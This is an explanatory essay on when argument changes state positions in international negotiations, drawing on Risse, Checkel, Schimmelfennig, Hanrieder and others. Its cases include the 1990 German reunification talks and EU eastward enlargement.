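# When Persuasion Works in International Negotiations and Institutions

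## What does it mean to persuade a state?

In the study of international relations, persuasion means using argument to change what a government believes or wants, without coercion or payment. Scholars disagree about how often this happens, and some doubt it happens at all on matters important to governments. Rationalists treat governments as entering negotiations with settled aims and using talk to exchange offers, threats and information. Constructivists hold that governments partly form their aims through contact with one another, so argument can sometimes change them. Since about 2000, much of the research has focused on scope conditions, the circumstances under which persuasion should occur or work better.

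A meeting at the end of May 1990 can be described either way. US President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Washington with their delegations to discuss Germany, which was about to reunify. Bush wanted the united country in NATO, the Western military alliance. Soviet policy since the 1950s had been that Germany could unite only if it became neutral. During the meeting, Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could stay in NATO if it chose to.

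In the bargaining account, Gorbachev took the best deal on offer, and the talks did not change what he wanted. The Soviet economy was in deep crisis and needed Western credits. Moscow could still bargain with its 300,000 troops in East Germany, its legal rights over Germany left from the Second World War, and its power to make German voters choose between unity and NATO in an election year. The West could offer money and promise limits on its forces in the East.

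In the arguing version of the story, Bush persuaded Gorbachev when he stopped talking about stability in Europe and appealed to the principle of self-determination. Both governments accepted the principles of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, under which a country may choose its own alliances, and the argument was that Germany should be no exception. Gorbachev agreed on the spot, which astonished his own delegation, and some of its members began quarrelling in front of the Americans.

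Both versions draw on an account by the German political scientist Thomas Risse in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, a 2017 collection that reprints his article *Let's Argue!* (2000). He thinks the second version explains the crucial moment, and that the two governments could settle the money only after they had agreed on the principle. The evidence for this is limited. Risse relies on Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who had both served on Bush's National Security Council staff, and he writes "if" they are correct.

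### Three logics of action

The two tellings rest on different ideas of why actors act. Risse takes two of these ideas from the organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen. Under the logic of consequentialism, an actor with given preferences works out which action will serve them best. Under the logic of appropriateness, an actor asks what someone in its position is supposed to do, and does it. A foreign ministry probably leaves another country's diplomatic bag unopened because foreign ministries aren't supposed to open them, not because it has calculated the costs.

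But rules don't always settle what to do, because two of them may conflict or nobody may be sure which one applies. Risse says that people then argue, and he treats arguing as a third logic, whose goal is a consensus based on reasons. Actors who argue in this sense open their view of the facts, and even their own interests, to challenge. He draws the three logics as the corners of a triangle and expects nearly all real behaviour to fall somewhere in the middle.

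Rhetorical action, which lies on the edge of the triangle, matters a good deal for diplomacy. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig uses the term for giving reasons in order to win, with no intention of being convinced oneself. If everyone does this, nobody changes position, so it works only when at least one listener is open to the argument. Risse puts the American side of the 1990 talks in this category, since the Americans held their position throughout while the Soviet leaders listened. Persuasion therefore doesn't require both sides to be open to changing their minds. The standard case may well be one convinced speaker and one undecided listener, and Crawford (2002), in *Argument and Change in World Politics*, likewise concentrates on people who argue from conviction and want to convince others.

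Rationalists reply that there is no need for a third logic, because an actor who wants to get its way has every reason to correct its own false beliefs and so should welcome a good argument. Risse attributes this view to Bernhard Zangl and Michael Zürn and grants much of it, but he answers that bargaining depends on a prior shared understanding. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, normally assumes that the players already agree on which moves exist and what each side is unsure about, without explaining how they came to agree. A union and an employer can haggle over wages without agreeing about the economy, but they have to accept each other as negotiating partners and settle whether pay should follow inflation, profits or productivity. If neither can impose its view, they have to settle these questions by reasoning with each other.

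The two camps therefore disagree less about beliefs than they seem to. Rationalists accept that a government can learn something and change its tactics, but they resist the claim that talk can change its aims.

### What an argument claims, and who judges it

The theory of arguing comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He holds that anyone who makes a serious statement also makes claims that a listener may challenge. Risse sorts these into three validity claims: that the statement is true, that the norm behind it is right, and that the speaker means it.

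The German talks contain all three kinds of claim. In February 1990 US Secretary of State James Baker argued to Gorbachev that a neutral Germany outside NATO would be more dangerous to the Soviet Union than one tied into the alliance. That is a claim about cause and effect, and evidence can count against it. Bush's appeal to self-determination in May was a claim about what is right. Throughout the year Western leaders also kept assuring Moscow that they did not mean to exploit its weakness, which was a claim about their own sincerity. Sincerity is the hardest to check, because a listener can compare words with deeds but in the end has to decide whether to trust the speaker.

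Habermas sets demanding conditions for a real exchange of this sort. The participants must be able to see the matter from each other's point of view. They need a "common lifeworld", a shared stock of language, history and norms. They must treat each other as equals, and the discussion must be public and open to everyone concerned. Threats, money and rank must not affect the result. He calls these conditions the ideal speech situation.

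No summit meets Habermas's ideal conditions for argument, and critics have called the idea utopian. Habermas replies that people have to assume these conditions when they argue, whether or not the conditions hold. Because they have the ideal in mind, everyone present can tell that the arguing has stopped when one side uses weapons or wealth to force the other to agree. This is a fair reply, but it is weaker against an objection that Risse takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who located power inside the discussion, in the rules about which arguments count as reasonable. In the UN Security Council, Cameroon has to work harder than the United States to get the same point taken seriously. Risse responds by loosening the conditions. He accepts unequal access, provided that rank does not decide what counts as a good argument among those in the room. It is hard to verify whether the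 Security Council meets even this looser condition.

A more practical way to separate arguing from bargaining is to look at who or what judges the claims. *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) reports on a set of case studies and borrows a distinction from Thomas Saretzki. Bargaining is dyadic, meaning that it involves only the two parties, who each judge whether the other's threat or promise is credible and whether the deal on the table is better than no deal. Arguing is triadic, because speaker and listener both refer to an outside authority they accept, which in diplomacy may be a treaty they have already signed, a widely held norm, or scientific evidence. A state that threatens to raise its tariff unless another state cuts its own is bargaining, but if it says the other's tariff breaks an agreement they both signed, it is arguing, and the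 reply has to address the agreement.

An audience can also serve as the third element, but this case is less clear, because a lawyer can convince a judge or jury without persuading the other side. In *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig* ("Talk Is (Still) Not Cheap", 2017), Risse accepts a correction from his former co-author Harald Müller that convincing a judge or jury differs from appealing to a standard that one's opponent shares.

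The triadic idea also helps answer critics who had argued that diplomats from very different cultures lack a shared lifeworld, the common ground on which arguing depends. Ulbert and colleagues found that diplomats constantly exchanged and answered arguments anyway, and proposed that existing treaties and institutions supply the reference points that they don't share through culture.

The team also dropped its initial assumption that people who argue must be seeking the truth. It had no reliable way to establish what negotiators were after, and it found that the assumption was unnecessary. Even a delegate with purely strategic motives has to answer objections and appear open to reason, because a delegate who repeats the same lines loses influence over the text. A strategic delegate may end up in rhetorical entrapment, forced to act on public words without any change of mind. Pure arguing turned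 out to be about as rare as pure bargaining, so the team came to treat the two as ends of a continuum. Reasons almost always outnumber threats in a negotiation, but as Risse remarks, one well-placed threat can do more than a hundred clever arguments, so counting sentences doesn't settle whether arguing or bargaining mattered.

### Persuasion, coercion and acculturation

Persuasion is one possible result of giving reasons. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel, whose work did the most to make the idea testable, borrows a definition from communications research, in which a communicator tries to change another person's belief, attitude or behaviour through a message, and the other person has some free choice. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) narrows this to argumentative persuasion, in which one party convinces another through reasons and principled debate. He excludes manipulative persuasion,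 in which political elites typically manipulate a mass public.

Governments change course for reasons other than argument. Suppose a government that has always refused to give up landmines signs a treaty banning them. It may have signed because a donor threatened to cut its aid. This is coercion, because the government signed to avoid losing the aid and its view of mines didn't change. Or it may have been persuaded, if its generals looked at the evidence and concluded that mines do their own troops and civilians more harm than good. It may also have signed because all its neighbours had, respectable countries are expected to sign such treaties, and staying out had become embarrassing.

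The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this last process acculturation. The state conforms because of social pressure to fit in, whether or not anyone is convinced by the norm's content. In *International Law and State Socialization*, Goodman and Jinks (2005) criticize much of international law for resting on the unexamined assumption that a treaty system must either coerce states or persuade them. Their later book, *Socializing States*, replaces "coercion" with the broader term "material inducement", which covers rewards as well as threats. They classify mimicry, identification with a group and the pursuit of status as acculturation.

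Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, makes nearly the same distinction in political science. He divides socialisation, the process by which newcomers adopt a group's ways, into persuasion and social influence. Social influence overlaps heavily with acculturation, since the state conforms for the sake of its standing with others.

A government's reason for signing an agreement matters to anyone designing an institution because it affects later compliance, yet governments with different reasons look identical on the day they sign. A government that has come to believe in a rule should keep to it even when no one is monitoring it. One that signed to get aid will probably comply for as long as the aid continues, while the compliance of one that signed to fit in depends on what its neighbours do.

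### What changes when a mind changes

The shallowest form of persuasion changes a government's beliefs about the facts. A changed belief often leads to a new strategy for reaching the same goals. Less often, an argument changes the government's preferences over outcomes, meaning the goals themselves. Ulbert and colleagues distinguish a weak effect of arguing, on knowledge and information, from a strong effect, on interests. Checkel separates simple learning, in which actors use new information to adjust their strategies, from complex learning, in which their interests change. He criticizes rationalist theories for allowing only simple learning.

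Crawford offers a handy way to see where an argument bites. She sets out political reasoning as a practical syllogism with three lines. The first states a goal, the second says what will bring the goal about, and the third draws the conclusion about what to do. An opponent can attack any of them:

- The goal may be undesirable, or not worth what it would cost.
- The claim about cause and effect may be false.
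- The conclusion may not follow, or the action may not be feasible.

Another option is to ignore the syllogism and offer a different argument. Crawford notes that people also reason by comparing the present case with an earlier one. Gorbachev did this when he told Baker that he did not want to see a replay of Versailles, the 1919 peace settlement after which Germany managed to rearm.

A successful challenge to the second line changes a government's strategy but not its goal. Only a challenge to the first line can change what the government wants. Aristotle, whom Crawford quotes, thought that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given, which would make persuading a government to change its goals rare almost by definition.

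The 1990 talks show how hard it is to separate a change of strategy from a change of preferences. According to Risse, the West German government changed only its strategy. Chancellor Helmut Kohl wanted unification from late 1989 onwards and adjusted its speed and form as events moved. Risse says the Soviet leaders changed their preferences over outcomes. They clearly did if the outcome in question is Germany's alliance. But if the outcome Gorbachev cared about was a Soviet Union safe from German power, Baker's argument changed only his view of how to achieve it. Whether the shift counts as deep or shallow depends on where the observer draws the line between means and ends. Bush's appeal to self-determination is a better candidate for a change of ends, because it did not appeal to Soviet safety. But Risse's own explanation is that the principle matched convictions Gorbachev already held, so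 Bush may have shown him what he was already committed to rather than given him a new goal.

Checkel's wording has a related problem, because he describes argumentative persuasion as a change in attitudes about cause and effect but then treats it as a route to new preferences. A change in these attitudes can lead to new preferences, but it doesn't have to, and a rationalist would not dispute evidence of changed attitudes alone.

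### Who exactly is persuaded?

Persuading a state means persuading particular officials, and the negotiator across the table often has little authority to change the state's position. Ulbert and colleagues assume that diplomats act on specific instructions meant to further their country's interests, so they regard multilateral negotiations as a hard test for arguing. A delegate who sees merit in the other side's case can interpret the instructions generously or ask the home government for new ones. Asking for new ones means persuading officials who did not hear the original argument and who have concerns of their own. Crawford likewise describes foreign policy as the product of existing beliefs and of arguments within and among groups of officials.

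A head of government can sometimes change policy without persuading his advisers. Gorbachev conceded the point himself, and Zelikow and Rice describe his advisers as almost physically distancing themselves from his words. Soviet policy changed anyway, partly because the state concentrated so much power at the top. In earlier work included in the 2017 collection, Risse observes that theories about what leaders learn have been especially popular as explanations of Gorbachev's reforms, and he thinks this is because of how the Soviet state was structured. When one person decides policy, what that person has learned explains a lot of it. In a country with strong parties, courts and ministries, a leader's change of mind might achieve very little. Checkel examined this contrast by comparing citizenship policy in centralised Ukraine and pluralist Germany.

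Advisers and experts can also persuade a state's leaders well before negotiations begin. Gorbachev's "new thinking" on security held that no country could make itself safe at the expense of its rivals. The Soviet foreign policy adviser Georgii Arbatov acknowledged that some of these ideas came from abroad, and named Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Other people's arguments had already made Gorbachev more receptive by the time Baker and Bush made their case, so a researcher who studied only the summit would give Bush too much of the credit.

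An official's conviction shapes policy only while that official stays in post. Gorbachev was out of power by the end of 1991, but the settlement on Germany lasted because the governments had put it in a treaty, which bound successors who had never heard the argument and might not have accepted it.

### Checkel's five conditions

If persuasion needs a particular person to be open at a particular moment, it should be possible to say when people are open. Checkel thought that constructivists had neglected this. They wrote that officials "learned" new norms from international organisations without saying what went on between teacher and pupil. To fill the gap he put forward five hypotheses, in which the "persuadee" is the target of the argument. In plain words, persuasion is more likely to work when:

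1. the target is in a new and uncertain situation, because the issue is new, a crisis has broken out or a policy has badly failed, and so has a motive to think hard about new information;
2. the target has few ingrained beliefs that contradict the message (Checkel calls such people novices);
3. the persuader is an authoritative member of a group to which the target belongs or wants to belong;
4. the persuader reasons seriously with the target, and does not lecture or make demands;
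5. the two of them talk in a private, insulated setting where the issue is less politicised.

Checkel drew the five conditions mainly from social psychology and communication research, which study how individuals change their attitudes, often in laboratory experiments. For the fifth, he relied more on political theorists such as Jon Elster. He called all five preliminary and noted that the psychological literature builds from particular findings, which sometimes conflict. It is an open question whether results about individuals apply to officials acting under instructions. Later researchers studied this question in treaty talks such as those on the International Criminal Court.

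The first two conditions hold few surprises for a rationalist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, already implies something like the second:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose two ministers hear a report that is four times as likely to appear if a certain danger is real as if it is not. The first minister was undecided, putting the probability of the danger at 50 per cent, and raises it to 80. The second had a settled view that the danger was remote, at 5 per cent, and raises it to about 17. Only the first is likely to change policy. But both ministers could have reached these conclusions by reading the report alone. Checkel claims that his other three conditions add what Bayes' rule leaves out: who is speaking, in what manner and in what company. A Bayesian could answer that a trusted speaker simply makes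 the evidence stronger. That answer has some merit for the third condition, which concerns the speaker, but is less convincing for the fourth and fifth, which concern manner and company.

Checkel also warns that successful persuasion may be bad. Small, private groups whose members trust each other are good places to change minds, but psychologists also find groupthink in such groups, meaning that members talk each other into a mistake.

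Checkel's list only partly matches the one that comes from Habermas. Both include serious deliberation, and both include uncertainty, at least as *Let's Argue!* adapts Habermas's philosophy to diplomacy. In that version, arguing becomes more likely the less actors know about their situation and the less sure they are of their own interests. But Habermas wants the discussion to be public and open to all concerned, while Checkel expects more from private discussion. Habermas also wants the speaker's standing not to matter, whereas Checkel considers an insider's authority an advantage. And the novice, Checkel's ideal listener, may share the least of the common background on which Habermas thinks arguing depends.

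The lists differ partly because Habermas asks when an agreement deserves to count as reasoned, while Checkel asks when people in fact change their minds. People also change their minds for poor reasons, and Checkel's third condition shows this most clearly. A target who accepts an argument because it comes from the leading figure in a group it hopes to join may have been convinced, or may only be trying to get in, which would be acculturation by the definitions above.

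## How can persuasion be told apart from pressure, incentives and conformity?

When a government changes its position, researchers have trouble telling whether it was convinced or had another motive, such as ambition. The new position is usually on record, but the reason for it often isn't, and the government's own explanation is weak evidence. A government that gave in to a threat would rather say that it was persuaded. Ministers who were convinced by another country's arguments also sometimes tell voters at home that they had no choice.

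Incentives and persuasion can also work together. Suppose a donor offers a government aid if it reforms its prisons. The government sets up a commission, which is persuaded that the reform is a good idea regardless of the aid. Nobody would have considered the reform without the offer, but the commission might still have rejected it if the arguments had not been convincing. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the government would have changed without the aid, and separately whether it would have done so without the arguments, than to ask which was the real cause.

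### The tests and what they leave open

The simplest check is to compare what a participant wanted before the talks with what it accepted afterwards. Ulbert and colleagues compare the outcome that the main participants had in mind at the start with the final text, and they look at reasons as well as positions. This excludes cases where a delegation praises the other side's arguments without changing its position, but it doesn't show why a delegation changed its position. The starting point can also mislead, because negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop, and dropping them looks like a change of mind, so an internal paper from before the talks is better evidence than an opening speech.

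Ulbert and colleagues attribute a change of view to arguing only if the alternative explanations fail. They also don't treat a successful negotiation as a sign that arguments worked, since bargaining alone can produce a deal.

Timing can help test some of the alternatives to persuasion. If Risse is right, the two governments in the German talks of 1990 agreed on the principle before they settled the financial terms, which seems to count against the idea that the West bought Gorbachev's consent. But Gorbachev knew that the Soviet Union needed credits and could guess who would provide them. Someone who expects a reward can act before anyone offers it, so the order of events weakens the payment explanation but doesn't rule it out.

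A more ambitious approach is to work out what the talks would have produced if only power and interests had counted, and then look for departures from that. Hanrieder (2008), in *Moralische Argumente in den Internationalen Beziehungen* ("Moral Arguments in International Relations"), notes that several studies of norms work this way. If a small state with no money to offer gets its wording into a treaty over the objections of a large one, threats and payments probably don't explain it. Ulbert and colleagues saw powerful participants move towards the arguments of weaker ones in several of their cases. They also suggest looking for departures earlier in the process, such as when a subject reaches the agenda although powerful states wanted to keep it off, or when the parties settle on a definition of the problem that the strongest of them did not want.

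All this depends on knowing the governments' interests. Researchers often infer a government's interests from its positions, which is circular, and if they overlook an interest, they will mistake self-interest for persuasion. Even when they identify the interests correctly, they have ruled out only threats and deals. A powerful state may also give way to a weak one out of embarrassment, or because all its allies have already signed.

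To get closer to motives, Checkel checks whether officials give consistent reasons in different settings. An official who only pretends to have changed his mind will probably give different reasons to a foreign interviewer, his party and his colleagues, because each audience wants to hear something different. Someone who believes the argument has less cause to vary it. Checkel adds that this check can expose imitation, since an official who copied a policy from a neighbour to save trouble should have little to say about its merits in any setting.

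Consistency is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks when all the statements are public. Governments have to stay consistent with their past statements because critics would attack any contradiction, and ministries give all their staff the same line to take. Comparing public statements with private ones would be more useful, but researchers seldom get to hear the private ones. People who have to defend a policy for years also often come to believe in it. Their belief is then genuine and consistent, but it can't explain the decision because it formed afterward.

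Repeated interviews help with this last difficulty because they record what a person believed at different times. Checkel interviewed 85 participants in debates about citizenship and minority rights, some of them in Ukraine, and interviewed the same person again later whenever he could. He asked people to step outside their own thinking and describe the meetings they had attended. If they had been in small groups or one-to-one talks, he asked them to rank four descriptions (coercion, bargaining, emulation and persuasion) and then asked whether the ranking had changed over time. A ranking works better here than a yes-or-no question because it allows for mixed causes.

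But the four descriptions aren't equally flattering. Most officials would rather say that a good argument persuaded them than that they were bullied or copied their neighbours, and they may sincerely remember it that way. Checkel therefore checked the interviews against press coverage, law journals, reports by non-governmental organisations and confidential Council of Europe documents. This is process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents and interviews to see which cause was at work. He calls his two country studies plausibility probes and says that two cases can't separate the effects of five hypotheses.

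The last common test is whether different states give the same reasons. Ulbert and colleagues propose that the more the parties agree on why they support a treaty, the more likely they are to have reached a reasoned consensus. If one government backs a ban on a pesticide because it poisons rivers and another because its own factories make the substitute, they have compromised without either convincing the other. The test also works for failed negotiations, because delegations can come to agree on why they can't reach a deal.

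This test can mistake conformity for persuasion, because governments that want to fit in will repeat the approved reasons, perhaps more faithfully than governments that have thought about the matter. Word-for-word agreement is therefore rather poor evidence of persuasion. It would be more telling if a delegate applied the shared reason to a case the text doesn't cover, especially if doing so hurt the delegate's own side. The test can also miss real persuasion, since two governments may change their minds because of different arguments.

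Checkel recommends using several tests together, which is better than relying on one. This works best when the tests fail in different ways, but most of these tests fail in the same way. For example, a government may give in because refusing would contradict its own earlier statements. It has changed its position, nobody paid or threatened it, the result goes against its interests and those of stronger states, and in public it gives the same reasons as everybody else. It passes almost every test, and only private evidence would show that it hasn't changed its mind.

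### Winning without convincing

Frank Schimmelfennig based his account of the European Union's eastward enlargement on this possibility. After 1989 the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join. Germany, Britain and Denmark were fairly keen. France, Spain, Portugal and Greece were among the more reluctant, since enlargement threatened to bring competition for farm and regional subsidies and to move the Union's centre eastwards.

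The governments reluctant to admit new members had the stronger bargaining position. Admitting a member requires unanimity, the applicants needed the Union far more than it needed them, and the governments in favour had no credible threat to make. Based on power and interests, the applicants should have got only trade and association agreements. But in 1993 the heads of government agreed in Copenhagen that these countries could join once they met certain conditions, and eight of them became members in 2004.

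In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig explained the result by rhetorical action, or arguing only to win. He argued that the applicants and their friends used the Community's own words against the reluctant members. For decades the Community had presented itself as a union open to every European democracy and blamed the Iron Curtain for keeping half the continent out. A government that had signed up to these statements could hardly say in public that it would rather keep its subsidies. It could raise practical difficulties and haggle over the terms, but it couldn't block enlargement in principle without damaging its credibility as a member of the community. On his account, this rhetorical entrapment changed what the reluctant governments did, while their preferences stayed much the same.

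Enlargement is a difficult case for anyone who treats surprising outcomes as evidence of persuasion. It was surprising given power and interests, and arguments did make the difference, but the best-known explanation does not require the governments that gave way to have changed their minds.

The account also has limits. Hanrieder, who is sympathetic to it, accepts that a theory which starts from fixed interests can explain a change in behaviour but must treat a change in people's ultimate goals as an anomaly. She reports Schimmelfennig's answer that people follow an issue with different degrees of attention, so strategic speakers can win over an audience that knows or cares less than they do. That seems right, but it partly concedes the point, because it again allows for listeners who can be convinced.

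The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson went further in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007) and left motives out. Since nobody can observe a politician's motives, they prefer to study what politicians can say in public that an audience will accept. Their model has a claimant, an opponent and an audience. The claimant describes the issue in certain terms and says what follows. The opponent can reject the terms, or accept them and deny that the conclusion follows. If the audience would accept neither reply, the opponent has to give way, whatever it privately thinks. Krebs and Jackson call this rhetorical coercion.

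Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel whose men are liable for conscription. Israeli politicians had long justified the unequal position of other Arab citizens partly on the grounds that they did not serve in the army. Druze leaders argued that, by the same reasoning, the Druze should have equal treatment because they did serve. Officials who denied this claim would have undercut an argument they were using against other Arab citizens.

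Unlike persuasion, rhetorical coercion needs an audience that already shares some public standard, because without one the opponent can simply say no. Persuasion can work between two people in private, and Checkel expects it to work better there. Rhetorical coercion is therefore a poor explanation when a government gives way in a meeting that nobody else will ever hear about. A government that gives way in a public meeting may still have been persuaded, because people sometimes change their minds in front of an audience too.

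An audience of lawyers and diplomats can hold a powerful state to standards it would like to escape. Bower (2015), in *Arguing with law*, examined American efforts to exempt US personnel from the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court. The United States combined pressure with legal argument, and the Court's supporters replied with legal arguments of their own. The UN Security Council temporarily gave in to the American demands, but the counter-arguments narrowed the exemptions, and the United States failed to change general practice permanently. Bower doesn't claim that either side convinced the other. He thinks law has particular force in such disputes because a state that makes a legal claim must work within existing rules.

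Theorists who follow Habermas object that insincere argument shouldn't work at all. Hanrieder finds this objection in the work of Nicole Deitelhoff, a German political scientist who took part in the comparative project with Ulbert, Risse and Müller. If all the participants use norms only as tools, they all know this about each other, so none of them is under pressure to keep up appearances. Deitelhoff therefore holds that a norm can influence people only if enough of them believe in it.

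Hanrieder replies with a point from the philosopher J. L. Austin. If someone makes a promise with no intention of keeping it, he has still made a promise, and others can hold him to it. Norms are also public facts, and nobody can cancel one by privately not believing in it. Diplomats can't read each other's minds any better than scholars can, so a diplomat has to consider that others may be sincere about a norm and that breaking it might have consequences.

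Belief still matters despite her reply, because the pressure lasts only while people suspect that others care about the norm. That suspicion seems unlikely to survive for decades if nobody ever cared.

### Talk as information

Many game theorists would explain a change of position after a conversation more simply, as the result of new information. They call communication cheap talk when sending a message doesn't itself make the speaker worse off or commit anybody to anything. Cheap talk can still inform a listener who has reason to think the speaker wants roughly the same thing.

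Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain chemical is dangerous. A ban would cost 30, and leaving the chemical on sale would cost 100 if it is dangerous. The expected cost of doing nothing is 20, so the minister doesn't ban it. Then a foreign colleague who knows the truth says that the chemical is dangerous. If the minister is certain that the colleague is honest, the ban goes ahead. If the colleague's country makes the substitute and he would say "dangerous" whether or not it was true, the minister learns nothing from his statement and still doesn't ban the chemical.

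Usually the minister will be somewhere in between. Say she gives an even chance that he is honest and an even chance that he would say it regardless. Her new estimate of the danger is then:

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The expected cost of doing nothing is now about 33, which is more than 30, so she bans the chemical. If she had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that he was honest, her estimate would have risen only to about 29 per cent, and she would have left the chemical on sale. A small difference in trust reverses her decision, even though her goals and her view of the costs stay the same.

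This is persuasion in the shallow sense, so cheap talk challenges only the claim that arguments change goals. An observer who saw the ban follow the conversation might easily conclude that the minister had come to care more about public health, even if the minister's goals had not changed.

The theory that talk works only by passing on information has more difficulty explaining why arguments that contain no new information succeed. When Bush appealed to self-determination in 1990, Gorbachev already knew the principle and knew that his government had accepted it, so according to the theory the appeal should have had no effect. A game theorist can answer that Bush did tell Gorbachev something new, which was that the Americans would insist on this principle and could defend a deal in those terms. That is possible, but if every effective argument is assumed to have carried some hidden information,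 no evidence could count against the theory.

Scholars in Germany argued over this question in the journal *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen* during the 1990s. Hanrieder says the dispute ended in a kind of agreement that neither model could replace the other and that scholars should work out where each applied. Risse points to newer rational-choice work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which reasons can change preferences without any new information, so constructivists are no longer the only ones who can describe a change of goals.

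### Incentives in Eastern Europe and careers in Brussels

Close study of single decisions does not show how often each cause is at work. Judith Kelley took up that question in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004), which examined policy towards ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania after the Cold War. The main minorities were Russian speakers in the two Baltic states and Hungarians in the other two. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe all wanted the four governments to treat these minorities better.

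Sometimes the institutions only advised, criticised and praised, which Kelley treats as normative pressure. At other times they also made membership depend on a change of policy. The same government could face normative pressure alone on one law and an added membership condition on another, so Kelley could compare its responses. She combined a statistical analysis with case studies.

Governments rarely changed policy in response to normative pressure alone, particularly when domestic opposition was strong. Most changes came when institutions made them a condition of membership. Normative pressure still had some influence, because the institutions' advice often guided the content of the new laws.

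Kelley's findings are evidence against expecting argument alone to overcome determined domestic opposition, but they are weaker evidence about persuasion in general. Her category of normative pressure includes shaming as well as persuasion, so her comparison can't separate the two. The institutions also kept arguing when they set conditions, so she could observe argument without incentives but hardly ever incentives without argument. Finally, she measured policy rather than beliefs, and some officials may have accepted the institutions' case but lacked the votes to act on it until membership was at stake.

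Liesbet Hooghe's 2005 article, *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, examined whether individual senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, acquire their pro-European views at work or already hold them when they arrive. The Commission is a favourable case for finding that work shapes their views, because it is largely independent of the member governments, its job is to promote common European interests, and its officials often stay for many years. If the Commission can't shape the views of its own staff, a conference that meets for two weeks a year is unlikely to change the views of its participants.

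Hooghe used surveys of top permanent officials from 1996 and 2002. If the institution shapes opinions, officials who have spent longer in it should support its norms more strongly, other things being equal. She compared the influence of time in the institution with that of the officials' earlier backgrounds, including work in a national ministry, loyalty to a national party and experience of how their home country distributes authority.

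Support for supranational norms was fairly high among Commission officials, but their national backgrounds explained more of it than their time in the Commission did. An observer who saw widespread agreement might have credited the Commission with persuading its staff, when much of that agreement predated their arrival. The same can happen at a negotiation, because governments choose whom to send and people who volunteer for a committee tend to care about its subject already.

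Hooghe's result is about general attitudes to European integration, which people probably form early and hold firmly. A colleague's argument could still change an official's mind about fishing quotas or a draft directive. Comparing officials with long and short careers would also miss persuasion in the first months of the job.

### Who decides which argument was better?

In *The false promise of the better argument*, Hanrieder (2011) argues that genuine persuasion is "neither observable nor knowable", so better data would not satisfy her. In her view, scholars who claim to have found persuasion are relying on their own opinion of which argument was better.

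Hanrieder criticizes the Habermasian version of the theory, in which the better argument wins because it is better. To explain an outcome this way, a researcher has to identify the better argument and then show that it prevailed. To avoid choosing it by personal taste, Habermas's followers apply a formal standard, universality, which a norm meets, roughly, if everyone affected could accept it. Hanrieder thinks this standard only hides the researcher's choice.

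For example, states may disagree about whether an international court can try citizens of a country that hasn't joined it. Opponents say that no treaty binds a state that did not sign it, a principle that protects all states equally. Supporters say that nobody may commit genocide and go free, which protects all people equally. Both principles are universal in form, so a scholar who declares one of them the better argument has taken a side in the dispute. If that side wins, the scholar will conclude that the better argument prevailed.

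Hanrieder's 2008 article had already made this criticism in detail, using Deitelhoff's study of the creation of the International Criminal Court. Deitelhoff inferred "islands of persuasion" from shifts in position that neither states' original interests nor the wishes of the most powerful states could explain. Hanrieder objects that Deitelhoff excluded rhetorical action from the research design on the theoretical ground that it could not explain the influence of norms. As a result, anything that bargaining could not explain counted as persuasion. Hanrieder argues that persuasion and rhetorical action are competing hypotheses and should be tested against evidence.

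She also sees a political problem. If researchers know in advance which norm is right, they can only see a government that resists it as not yet persuaded, and the study of argument becomes the study of how to secure compliance. She would prefer scholars to stop ranking arguments and study which justifications people accept in practice, as some sociologists do.

Deitelhoff, Müller and their colleagues in the comparative project had stopped trying to establish negotiators' motives before either of her articles appeared. They asked instead whether arguments changed the course of a negotiation, and in what settings. Risse still defends this decision. He says that if researchers can show that arguments affected the result and that certain institutions make this more likely, governments can design institutions accordingly, and weak states get a real chance against strong ones.

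The reply is a good one for that purpose, because a small island state that wants its wording in a climate treaty may not care whether the large states agree with it or merely feel unable to oppose it.

The project doesn't answer whether anyone changed their mind. Hanrieder points out that it went on to study which conditions help arguments succeed, but not how those conditions work. Practical advice depends on knowing how they work. Suppose researchers find that arguments have more effect when observers are present. If observers help by shaming governments into keeping their word, negotiating in private will remove the effect. If they help by providing expert knowledge, governments could negotiate in private and keep the experts.

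Deitelhoff, in *Billiges Gerede und leeres Geschwätz?* ("Cheap Talk and Empty Chatter?", 2017), concedes much of this. She thinks the shift to studying effects made the research more productive and better connected to other fields, but that knowing when arguments are effective reveals little about how arguing creates obligations that people feel bound by. She worries that scholars may now be rewarding mere entrapment and missing the arguments that change how people see the world. Risse answers that he has too much respect for good diplomats to call their talk cheap. That may be fair, but it doesn't help distinguish governments that were persuaded from those that were trapped into agreeing.

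Hanrieder's own position is too strong in one respect. Nobody can observe an intention either, but criminal courts routinely decide whether a defendant had one from conduct, documents and timing. A researcher can also find out which argument a government acted on without knowing which argument was better. A bad argument can persuade people, and Checkel's definition allows for that. Hanrieder's criticism most seriously undermines studies that explain an outcome by the quality of the winning argument, or that treat whatever bargaining can't explain as persuasion.

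Motives are hard to establish, but the rival explanations lead to different expectations. A convincing case for persuasion would need a dated record of what officials thought beforehand, and confidential papers in which they give the same reasons as in public. The case would be stronger if they gained nothing by changing position and kept to the new position when they no longer had an audience. Few negotiations leave records that complete, and governments often keep the most useful papers closed for decades.

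## Are governments easier to persuade on new and uncertain issues?

Officials usually have little reason to think hard about an argument from abroad because they already have a policy that more or less works. Checkel's first condition for persuasion is met when this changes. A new issue leaves officials without a policy, a crisis can make the existing one look inadequate, and a serious failure discredits it. They then want information and have a motive to analyse it properly, even when it comes from foreigners. Under his second condition, novices are easier to persuade because they have little to unlearn and have made no speeches that a change of mind would contradict.

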